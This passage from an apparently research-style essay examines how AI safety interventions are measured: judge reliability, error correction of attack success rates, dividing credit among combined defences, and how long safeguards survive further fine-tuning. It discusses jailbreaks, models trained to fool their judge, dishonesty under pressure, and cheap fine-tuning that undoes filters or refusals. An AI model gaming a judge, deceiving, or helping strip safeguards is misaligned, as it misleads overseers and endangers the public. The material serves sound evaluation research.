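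| Cuts harm, but safe answers now look riskier | 2% | 0.9 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 3% |

The measurements would favour the intervention that prevents nothing over one that prevents nine tenths of the harm.

A change in OpenAI's safety training makes the last row a real concern. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. Safe-completion training multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for compliance with the safety policy and one for helpfulness, so a severe violation, which scores 0 for safety, gets no reward however helpful it is. A model can earn a high reward by answering in full when that is safe, by giving general information without the dangerous details, or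 by refusing and suggesting an alternative.

The policy changed as well. For requests about wrongdoing, the old policy was based on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions, while the new one is based on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A broad overview of how car thieves work may now be acceptable. A judge that looks for refusals would probably count that overview as a failure, and a judge that applies the old policy might too.

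Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair had the same architecture, data and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training used refusals or safe completions. The second pair, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. An automatic grader scored four responses from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The grader applied OpenAI's own content policies. The training reward also scores compliance with those policies, which may give safe-completion training an advantage.

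Human ratings provide a separate check. Three to five reviewers, who hadn't seen the policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated each as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe. If unsafe and borderline unsafe responses both count as harmful, the harmful-output rate in the controlled pair was 13% with refusal training and 10% with safe completions, a relative reduction of about 23%. The share rated unsafe fell by 33%. GPT-5 Thinking's harmful-output rate was a third lower than o3's, and its share of responses rated unsafe was half as large. A yes-or-no judge would have understated the benefit, because the remaining failures had also become milder.

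The automatic grading shows a similar shift in severity. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only unsafe responses, so calculating how often serious failures occurred also requires the rate of unsafe responses. In the controlled pair, safe completions did slightly worse than refusals on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly low in severity. The rest of their results make this plausible, but another language model assigned the severity scores, and its grading also contains errors.

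### How reliable are the judges?

Changing a judge's instructions can greatly change the measured rate of harmful outputs. Zhang wrote 12 prompts for one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. With some prompts, the judge had to assess each claim in a response separately, and with others it had to give an overall verdict. Half the prompts gave it the role of an expert. The judge then graded responses from six models to the 400 requests of HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's harmful-output rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording alone, with the same structure and role, changed measured rates by up to 20.1 points.

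Most of this variation came from copyright requests, where the judge's verdicts varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and chemical and biological harm varied by 4.3. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm, so the copyright figure probably reflects an unclear definition more than an unreliable judge. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which prompt produced the best verdicts.

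Different judges can disagree even more. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven judges label about 563,000 responses from 16 models. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge based on StrongREJECT and one based on Claude hardly agreed beyond chance (0.03). Kappa rose to 0.81 when the team kept only responses flagged by no judges or by at least five. But this filter discards disagreements by design, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well judges handle difficult responses.

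On a separate set of 42,899 responses, one of these judges flagged 3.1% and another flagged 25.1%. Jeon and colleagues report accuracy scores for this set, but the reference labels were assigned to the prompts, not the responses, so the scores can't show which judge was right about the responses.

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six judges' ratings of responses to questions in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly rated them safe. The judges agreed more about violence and other obvious harms.

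The same study shows why raw agreement is a poor test of a judge. When one judge assessed translations of the same responses for refusal, its verdicts matched 99.9% of the time, yet agreement corrected for chance was 0. The set contained almost no refusals, so answering "no" every time would have produced about the same raw agreement. Harmful responses can be just as rare after a successful intervention, so raw agreement can be misleading there too.

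Studies that compare judges with human labels reach different conclusions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under several attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless didn't help much, and neither did averaging the judges. For some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, so a majority vote can't be assumed to be correct.

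*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two other sets of human labels and got much better results. On 400 responses, some of them refusals, a version of StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The best judge, JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed 92.3% of the time. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, the same HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of one model's responses to plain requests.

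The choice of responses probably explains much of the gap. Schwinn and colleagues collected labels only for responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people rated 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless (the paper appears to have swapped the two percentages). That judge had therefore been wrong about every harmless response in the sample, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. If 900 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals, a judge that identifies those correctly but guesses on the other 100 is still right about 95% of the time, even though the ASR depends almost entirely on those 100.

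Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mu's other set contained none. It had 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them successful attacks. JADES agreed with people on 95.2% of the responses. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with them on 85.5%, but over a third of the responses it flagged were failed attacks. Labelling every response a failed attack would have matched the human labels 78% of the time. The human labels may also follow different rules. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to count an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, while one of Mu's sets comes from a project whose criterion is whether the answer is reasonably complete. Each of Mu's datasets also came from a team that had designed one of the judges, although JADES scored highest on both.

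This evidence does not give developers a single error rate to apply. A judge that does well on ordinary responses may do badly on the borderline responses that determine an ASR. Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off on prompts with disguised intent, where none of their seven judges had both the fewest missed violations and the fewest false alarms.

### When differences survive a change of judge

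A comparison between two systems can be right even when the measured rates of harmful output are wrong. If a judge has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both systems, and its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate, it will rank them correctly on average. A stricter judge would report higher rates of harmful output for both, but the difference between them would change only by a constant factor.

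Zhang graded the same responses with all 12 prompts, so the results give a rough test. The table uses the published rates to compare three pairs of models under each prompt. Each pair is two different models rather than one model before and after an intervention, but the comparison is calculated the same way.

| Pair | Lead of the first model's harmful-output rate | Relative difference | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
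| DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 | 10.1 to 32.3 points | 75% to 86% | Same under all 12 prompts |
| DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.5 to 15.7 points | 41% to 64% | Same under all 12 prompts |
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.8 to 7.2 points | −12% to 42% | Reversed under two, tied under one |

The direction of the difference is reliable for the first two pairs, but its size is less so. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 is three times as large under one judge prompt as under another, because DeepSeek V3 gave many responses that the judge could label either way, while GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2% under every prompt. The relative difference varied less for this pair, but the other pairs show that this doesn't always hold.

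Nguyen and colleagues also got mixed results. All three of their judges ranked Vicuna 7B as the least safe of the three models by a clear margin, but the ranking of the attacks changed completely from judge to judge. Attacks can drastically change the form of a response, for example by turning it into a story or a translation, and judges differ in how they handle these forms.

This suggests that a comparison of interventions is most likely to hold under a different judge if the effect is large, the harm is easy to define and the answers keep the same style. A system prompt that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often, in its usual words, may come close to meeting these conditions. Safe-completion training doesn't, because it replaces refusals with partial answers, which are harder to judge. A small difference between two methods of that kind could easily reverse under another judge.

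Running a second judge on saved responses takes little effort and can show that a result depends on the choice of judge. Agreement between the two judges is less informative than disagreement, because both may make the same mistake about the new style of response.

### Checking the judge on each system

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each type of attack. To do this for an intervention, evaluators would sample responses from both the baseline and the changed model, then mix them so that human labelers can't see which model wrote each one. The sample has to include responses the judge rated harmless, or it can't reveal harm the judge missed.

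With a TPR and an FPR for each system, a team can run the error equation backwards:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists make the same correction for imperfect medical tests. In the first example, (6.7% − 5%) / 0.85 gives the true rate of 2%. The formula also works when an intervention changes the judge's error rates, as long as each system's measured rate is corrected using that system's own TPR and FPR. In the example where safe completions look riskier, the measured rate is 21.4%, and (21.4% − 20%) / 0.7 again gives 2%.

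The accuracy of the correction depends on the labels used to estimate the FPR and TPR. If the 5% FPR came from 100 harmless responses, its Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. The lower end gives a corrected rate of 5.1%, and the upper end gives a negative rate, which is impossible. With 1,000 harmless responses, the corrected rate lies between about 0.2% and 3.4%. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the TPR or the measured rate, so a full interval would be wider.

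Measuring how much harm a judge misses takes more labeling after a successful intervention, because fewer responses are harmful. If 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 harmful ones, too few to estimate precisely what share of them the judge catches. A team can instead label a larger share of the responses that the judge flagged or rated borderline than of those it rated clearly safe, then weight the results by how often each group occurs. This helps most if little of the missed harm is among the responses rated clearly safe.

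Schwinn and colleagues use a correction that needs human labels only for flagged responses. They multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. In the first example, precision is 82% at baseline and 27% with the intervention, which gives corrected rates of 18% and 1.8%. Both rates are slightly too low because they omit harmful responses the judge missed, but the relative reduction is the correct 90%. The reduction is correct only if the judge's TPR is the same for both systems and the team measures precision separately for each. Applying the baseline's 82% to both would leave the reduction at 70%. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

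The judge in the final test should also differ from any judge used in training. A model trained to satisfy a judge may learn to write harmful responses that the judge misses, which would lower the judge's TPR for that model alone. Schwinn and colleagues found that human-rated harm didn't rise steadily with more rounds of attack optimisation, even for an attack that optimised for a judge's scores. They didn't test safety training, but it could exploit a judge's weaknesses in the same way.

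In a small test, people can label every response. Comparing two systems on 500 prompts, with one response from each system per prompt, requires 1,000 labels, less than a sixth of the number that Schwinn and colleagues collected. The result then depends on how well the labellers agree with one another and on the definition of harm they were given, rather than on an automatic judge.

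## Can credit be divided among interventions used together?

A released chatbot may have filtered training data, several rounds of tuning, a system prompt and one or more classifiers, and the developer often reports one harmful-output rate for the whole system. To find out how much each part contributed, a team has to test the system with some parts missing. Even with good test prompts and a perfect judge, the answer depends on which parts the team leaves out.

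Suppose a team sends the same 100 harmful requests to four versions of a system and gets these harmful-output rates:

| | No system prompt | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No tuning** | 40% | 20% |
| **Preference tuning** | 10% | 4% |

Tuning and the prompt together lower the rate of harmful outputs by 36 percentage points. An ablation measures the change from adding or removing one component. Tuning lowers the rate by 30 points when added alone to the bare model, and the prompt lowers it by 20. These add up to 50 points, which is more than the bare model's entire rate. Removing tuning from the finished system raises the rate by 16 points, and removing only the prompt raises it by 6. These add up to 22, which leaves 14 of the 36 points unexplained.

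Removing one component at a time can also make useful components look worthless. If two output classifiers catch exactly the same responses, switching off either one changes nothing. A developer who concluded that neither was needed and switched off both would lose all the protection they provided.

A full factorial design tests every combination of interventions. If each of k interventions can be on or off, there are 2ᵏ combinations, so two interventions have four and five have 32. Only the full table shows that tuning is worth 30 points if the team adds it before the prompt and 16 if it adds it after. The 14-point difference is the interaction between the two.

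### Shapley shares

The 14 points are easiest to understand as an overlap between the two interventions. Of the 40 requests that got a harmful response from the bare model, tuning alone fixes 30, the prompt alone fixes 20, and the two together fix 36. If neither intervention makes any response worse, and no request needs both, then only tuning fixes 16 of the requests, only the prompt fixes 6, either one fixes 14, and neither fixes the remaining 4. Whichever intervention the team adds first gets the credit for the 14.

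The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this in 1953, for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. Each player gets their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Tuning's share is the average of 30 and 16, or 23 points, and the prompt's is the average of 20 and 6, or 13. This splits the overlap of 14 evenly, and the shares add up to the full 36. With n interventions, the share of intervention i is

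$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the full set of interventions, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the reduction with only that group in place. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. These are orders of adding up, and needn't match the order in which a developer carries out the work. But the formula does require v(S) for every group, so it needs the full factorial.

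Shapley shares are a fair way to divide a total, but they don't predict what happens when a developer adds or removes an intervention. Tuning's share is 23 points, a change that no experiment in the table shows. Adding tuning to the bare model reduces harmful outputs by 30 points, and removing it from the finished system increases them by 16. The shares also depend on what counts as one component. If tuning and two classifiers would each remove the same 30 points alone, each gets 10. If the team lists the two classifiers as a single component, tuning's share rises to 15, although the system is the same.

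### Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale

The effect of tuning in the example can be expressed in three ways:

| Measure | Tuning without the prompt | Tuning with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point reduction | 30 points | 16 points |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 80% |
| Odds ratio | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In percentage points, tuning helps less when the prompt is also used, partly because there is less harm left to remove. In relative terms, it helps slightly more with the prompt, and its effect on the odds is the same with or without it. Papers using the same four rates could therefore report that the two interventions interfere with each other, reinforce each other or work independently, depending on the measure.

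The scale for judging whether interventions interact should depend on how they work. If tuning halves a model's attempts at harmful output and a data filter halves the share of those attempts that are usable, neither changes the other's relative reduction, so the relative scale is the natural one for defining "no interaction". For two rounds of ideal preference tuning on a given prompt, the natural scale is the odds.

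Some interactions remain whatever scale is used. If tuning lowers the rate of harmful outputs only when a certain prompt is present, it has an effect with the prompt and none without it, whether the change is measured in percentage points, percent or odds. The same is true of an intervention that helps in one setting and does harm in another. Developers most need to know about these interactions, because a good result in one configuration is then little evidence of how the intervention will perform in another.

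Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects, because all four rates contribute sampling error. With a separate set of 500 prompts for each version in the example, the 95% interval is about 25 to 35 points for tuning's effect on the bare model and about 8 to 20 points for the interaction. To distinguish an interaction of 3 points from zero, the team would need around 2,250 prompts per version, or somewhat fewer if all four versions answered the same prompts.

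### Tuning and instructions

Changing a prompt takes little effort, so complete designs are easiest to find where one factor is an instruction. The toxicity test by Ouyang and colleagues used such a design and found an interaction between tuning and the instruction. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text. Human ratings and automatic scores both showed this over 1,729 prompts. A Shapley share over the conditions with and without that instruction would give tuning half the credit for a reduction that appears only when the instruction is present, so the share wouldn't help an operator whose prompt doesn't include it.

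Grok 4's system prompt includes a refusal policy that tells the model to decline requests showing a clear intent to cause serious harm. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that including the policy "greatly reduces" the rate at which the model answers harmful queries. The card gives an answer rate of 0% for plain harmful queries, at most 1% when testers tried to defeat the safeguards, and 14% for harmful tasks that involve using tools. It gives no matching rates without the policy, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Grok 4 also has safety training and input filters, and any of the three could be mainly responsible for the low rates.

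A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) did publish figures with and without an instruction, though for dishonesty instead of harmful outputs. The test has 1,000 questions that put pressure on the model to contradict its own beliefs. xAI ran the model with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and with and without added lines telling it to be truthful:

| Rate of dishonest responses | No honesty instruction | Honesty instruction |
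|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | 63% | 54% |
| **With reasoning** | 47% | 21% |

This is a full factorial design, although xAI doesn't present it as one. The instruction removes 9 points without reasoning and 26 with it, so the two factors together remove more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction also appears on the odds scale, where the instruction's odds ratio is 0.69 without reasoning and 0.30 with it. If each rate is based on all 1,000 questions, the interval for the 17-point interaction is about 11 to 23, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Shapley's method assigns 24.5 of the 42 points to reasoning and 17.5 to the instruction, splitting equally the 17 points that appear only when both are present. The Grok 4 card offers a plausible mechanism in which a model with a reasoning phase can work through the instruction before it answers.

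The effect of an instruction also varies between models. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 580 tasks that required tools such as a calendar or an order database. In about a third of the tasks, the tools returned errors, partial data or planted instructions. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised the score by 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but by only 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, and lowered it by 0.3 for GPT-5.2 Pro. A change of 0.3 points is about two tasks in 580, so the instructions may have had no effect on those three models. The score measures whether the model made the right tool calls and gave a correct answer, which is broader than avoiding harm.

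Naik and colleagues also tested guardrails, which automatically check each tool call before it runs and send it back if something is wrong. For every model, guardrails raised scores more than the instructions did, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. They call the gains complementary, but they never tested the two defences together. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained 7.7 points from the guardrails, the two might together add 13.2 points if they correct different mistakes, or little more than 7.7 if they correct the same ones. The size of the guardrail gains is also uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the guardrails and judged the results.

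### Examples that undo a safety prompt

Two pieces of the same prompt can interact as well. Wang and colleagues added three example exchanges to a role prompt, which tells the model that it is a safe assistant, and to a task prompt, which tells it to give safe responses. The examples were either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. The team then ran six attacks on small open models, using the 520 requests of AdvBench. For Qwen-7B-Chat, the attack success rates (ASRs) with ordinary examples were:

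| | No examples | Three ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety prompt** | 21.0% | not tested |
| **Role prompt** | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| **Task prompt** | 3.5% | 24.7% |

The task prompt was the better of the two safety prompts until the team added three harmless example exchanges, after which the model did worse than with no safety prompt. An ablation of the task prompt alone would have shown a 17.5-point improvement, but a developer who then added a few examples for unrelated reasons could have lost all of that improvement.

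Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. Their data support the second claim better than the first. With a role prompt, the largest gain was 4.5 points, and the paper reports average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for the two kinds of example. But those averages leave out the one model that reasons before answering, which did worse with the examples, while the averages for task prompts include it. Over all five models, ordinary examples have an average effect of +0.1 points with a role prompt and −6.6 with a task prompt. For examples of refusals, the average effects are −0.9 and −8.7. Across all four of the paper's datasets, the average effect with a role prompt is also slightly negative.

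The table has no result for the examples on their own, so it isn't clear whether they interfere with the task prompt or make Qwen-7B-Chat easier to attack in general, with the role prompt offsetting that effect. The team also tested only one wording of each kind of prompt, so the difference may come more from the specific wording than from whether the prompt describes a role or a task. The effect of examples can also depend on training. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that harmless examples made an OLMo model more compliant with harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but not after DPO.

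### When one intervention is built on another

In an early side-by-side test of several interventions, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot behave badly in conversation (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The software assigned each worker's conversations to models at random, and the workers didn't know which model they had. The workers made 38,961 attempts on four versions of the chatbot, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters.

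| Version | Prompt with 14 model conversations | Best of 16 responses | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | no | no |
| Prompted | yes | no | no |
| Rejection sampling | yes | yes | no |
| RLHF | yes | no | yes |

The plain version had a single example conversation, just enough to make it act as a chatbot. In rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 responses and a preference model picked the least harmful. The preference model was trained on the workers' choices of the more harmful response. RLHF trained the prompted model to score well with the same preference model.

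The prompt made almost no difference. It had reduced toxicity in earlier work with fixed test prompts, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest that live attackers are a harder test. Rejection sampling was the most effective of the three interventions. RLHF became more effective as the models grew, and at 52 billion parameters it matched rejection sampling on the preference model's harm score.

The table has four of the eight possible combinations, and both of the stronger interventions include the prompt. The results therefore show what RLHF adds to a prompted model, but not what it would do for a plain one. They also don't show that Anthropic could have dropped the prompt from the RLHF recipe, because reinforcement learning started from a model that the prompt had already shaped, and a different starting point might have produced a different result. No one tested RLHF and rejection sampling together.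 Their effects may well overlap a great deal, since both use the same preference model.

Because that preference model also supplied the harm scores, RLHF and rejection sampling had an advantage in the test. The workers' own ratings of their success don't have this problem. By those ratings, rejection sampling was still the hardest to attack, but the trend with model size disappeared. These ratings are noisy, however. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original worker had a kappa of only 0.32, or 0.49 for yes-or-no ratings.

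### Safety built into pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to divide credit among changes to the pretraining data. They worked with models of 1.7 billion parameters. Two automatic scorers rated each web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted. The full recipe does different things with different texts:

- Texts with a score of 0 stay as they are.
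- A language model rewrites texts with scores of 1 to 3 to put the harmful content in context. In one example, the caption of a photograph of a lynching becomes a parent's explanation to a child.
- Texts with scores of 4 or 5 become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
- A language model turns those dialogues into moral lessons in the style of ordinary web pages.
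- A special warning tag appears at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

Before any further training, the standard model had an ASR of 44% and the safety-pretrained model 11%. The team then gave both models instruction tuning that included examples of refusals. The gap almost disappeared, and the paper describes all the models as close to zero. Finally, the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a harmless set of school maths problems. The standard model's ASR rose to 38.8%, compared with 8.4% for the full recipe.

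The paper also reports that the maths training nearly quadrupled the standard model's ASR, to 38.8%, so its ASR before that training was about 10%, which is not quite "close to zero". The safety-pretrained model's ASR may therefore have still been several points lower than the standard model's after safety tuning.

The credit safety pretraining gets depends on when the team measures its effect. It reduces harmful outputs by 33 points in the untuned model, but by at most about 10 in the tuned model, because refusal training removes most of the same harm. A developer who ran an ablation at release might decide that safety pretraining wasn't worth doing. After a little harmless fine-tuning, though, the reduction rises to 30 points. This matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune them. Comparisons between stages are rougher than those within a stage, because untuned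 models only continue text and the team had to rewrite the test requests as unfinished passages for them.

Maini and colleagues then built up the data recipe one step at a time. All of these rates come from after the maths training:

| Pretraining data | ASR | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All raw text | 38.8% | |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten texts | 33.6% | −10.2 |
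| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works for precise technical knowledge but not for toxicity.

The paper credits the moral lessons with the largest gain. The recipe that includes them had the lowest rate, but adding them produced the smallest of the three reductions. Even the corrected ranking of the steps may not mean much, because the team added the parts in only one order. Four changes can be added in 24 orders and make 16 combinations, of which the table has five. The refusal dialogues and the moral lessons come from the same harmful texts, and both explain why a request is harmful, so their effects probably overlap. The team added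 the dialogues first, so the reduction measured for the dialogues includes any effect the two share. If the team had added the lessons first, the lessons could easily have shown the 8.5 reduction and the dialogues the 5.1.

The most useful combination missing from the table is the raw text plus all three additions. The filter raised the ASR by 5 points when nothing replaced the deleted text, and every later step kept it. With the rewritten texts, dialogues and lessons present, the filter might still raise the ASR by 5 points, or it might lower it. The table doesn't show which, so a developer who wants to use the same method doesn't know whether to include the filter.

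Differences of 5 points are also small compared with the variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues found gaps of up to 9 points between models that differed only in their random seed, so establishing the effects of filtering and moral lessons would take several runs for each.

The warning tags raise a similar problem. Maini and colleagues compare a model trained with the tags in pretraining, which had an ASR of about 8% after the maths training, with a standard model given the tags only during instruction tuning, which had an ASR of about 30%. They conclude that the tags have to be introduced early. But 8% is also the rate for the full recipe, so the first model was apparently also trained on the rewritten texts, dialogues and lessons. Those bring the rate to 20% without any tags. If so, only about 12 of the 22 points could be due to the tags, and the search procedure may account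 for some of those.

### Why few teams run every combination

Testing every combination of the four data changes would have taken 16 pretraining runs. Each additional change would double that number, and even a second run is often too expensive.

Interventions applied after pretraining add far less to the cost of testing, because a team can copy a pretrained model and tune each copy differently. Testing every combination of a data filter, preference tuning, a system prompt and an output classifier takes 16 tests but only two pretraining runs, one with the filter and one without. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, after farm experiments in which irrigation had to cover a whole field while fertiliser could vary from strip to strip. Its weakness is that all eight filtered systems come from one pretraining run. If that run happened to turn out well by chance, all eight would look better,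 and the team would wrongly attribute the improvement to the filter.

When several changes affect pretraining, a team can run a carefully chosen half of the combinations. For changes A, B and C, it could train three models with one change each and a fourth with all three. The team can then estimate the average effect of each change, assuming that no two changes interact. If B and C do interact, the four runs can't separate that interaction from the effect of A.

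The other way to save money is to run the full design on small models. This can show whether a component has any effect, whether it does harm by itself, and which pairs seem to overlap, but it is much less reliable for estimating the size of an effect. In Ganguli and colleagues' harm scores, RLHF was clearly weaker than rejection sampling in the smaller models and equal to it in the largest. A factorial experiment at 2.7 billion parameters would have underestimated RLHF's contribution at 52 billion. Small models are particularly poor for testing system prompts, since a prompt's effect depends on how well the model follows instructions.

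Running the same factorial experiment at two or three small sizes would show whether an interaction grows, shrinks or stays the same as models get larger. The developer could then save the expensive runs for combinations whose results would change a decision. For Maini and colleagues' recipe, that might mean training just two large models, one with the whole recipe and one with the raw text put back.

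## When are two equal reductions not equally good?

Two interventions can reduce harmful outputs by the same amount in an ablation even when one is clearly the better choice. One reduction may disappear as soon as someone trains the model further. One intervention may also leave users with fewer useful answers than the other, or increase a risk that the ablation didn't measure.

### How long the reduction lasts

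O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter for dangerous biology with safeguards that a developer adds after pretraining. The main one, circuit breaking, trains a small set of extra weights to scramble the model's internal processing of text on the unwanted subject and leave other text alone. At first the two methods performed similarly. Circuit breaking lowered scores on the multiple-choice exam slightly more than filtering did. On a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without being shown the alternatives, filtering did slightly better and brought scores down to chance. Neither method did much damage to general knowledge. Based on these results, a developer would probably pick circuit breaking, because it doesn't require a new pretraining run.

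The team then trained the models further on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. Earlier circuit-breaking safeguards had failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also soon disabled circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. This matters even when nobody intends harm, because companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents.

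In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much training. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this filter would take less than $100 of computing. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien's team says the models withstood that many. Maiwald's team also ran its own experiments, removing viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences and then training the filtered models on the missing data. This restored most of the lost performance for at most about $80, although larger models cost more.

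Data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but O'Brien and colleagues drew their data from a family of datasets and exams for which they cite a cost of over $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Their filter is therefore far more durable than circuit breaking, but perhaps not enough to stop someone who already has the documents.

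O'Brien and colleagues' results are all scores on exams about harmless, related biology, not counts of harmful responses. A model that scores at chance probably can't recall the correct facts needed for a dangerous answer. This should lower the rate of harmful outputs if only usable answers are counted, but not necessarily if every attempt is. The size of the reduction is unknown. The durability may not extend to other harms either. O'Brien and colleagues also tested variants of Maini and colleagues' models, which had been filtered for harmful text in general. These variants didn't consistently resist hostile further training better than unfiltered models, even though Maini and colleagues' full recipe had kept most of its benefit after harmless maths training.

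Filtering also has a weakness that circuit breaking lacks, which is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 biology questions from research abstracts, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking tended to fail even then. Using both safeguards gave the broadest protection, since filtering still works after further training and circuit breaking interferes with the use of supplied text. No model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. Testing without abstracts would overstate how well filtering works for a chatbot with web search, though a person with the same search tool could often find the passage without the chatbot.

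### Later training by the developer

A developer that keeps its model's weights private prevents strangers from retraining the model, but usually continues to train it itself. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested what happens to safety training when training for helpfulness follows it. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with simulated tools. Most of the 144 tasks were legitimate but risky. One asked for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without giving the dose, and a safe agent would find out or ask instead of guessing. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

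Plaut used DPO on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Let S stand for safety training alone, H for helpfulness training alone, and S,H for safety training followed by helpfulness training. The share of the safety gain that survives is

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Suppose a model scores 2.6 for safety after safety training alone, 1.3 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.4 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Persistence, the share of the safety gain that survives the later training, is then (2.4 − 1.3)/(2.6 − 1.3), or about 85%. The baseline is the model with helpfulness training alone, which makes the comparison with the 2.4 model fair because both have had helpfulness training. If the baseline were instead the original model, and that model scored 1.5, the surviving share would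 be (2.4 − 1.5)/(2.6 − 1.5), or about 82%.

In Plaut's experiments, persistence averaged 84% at both training strengths, with 95% intervals of 79% to 90% and 76% to 94%. It ranged from 64% to 105% across individual models. When the order was reversed, on average only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gain survived the safety training.

The formula would also give 100% if the helpfulness training had done nothing. The training did raise helpfulness and lower safety, but only a little, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that this particular training was weak. All the evidence also comes from one set of tasks.

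Refusals can be much less durable. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models that developers had trained to reason through problems in subjects such as maths and programming. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, the rate was 60% to 95%, depending on the model. (The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, with a cut-off of only 2, so some of these answers may have been mild.) The models could still recognise harm. When asked whether the same requests were safe, they classified 95% to 99% of them correctly.

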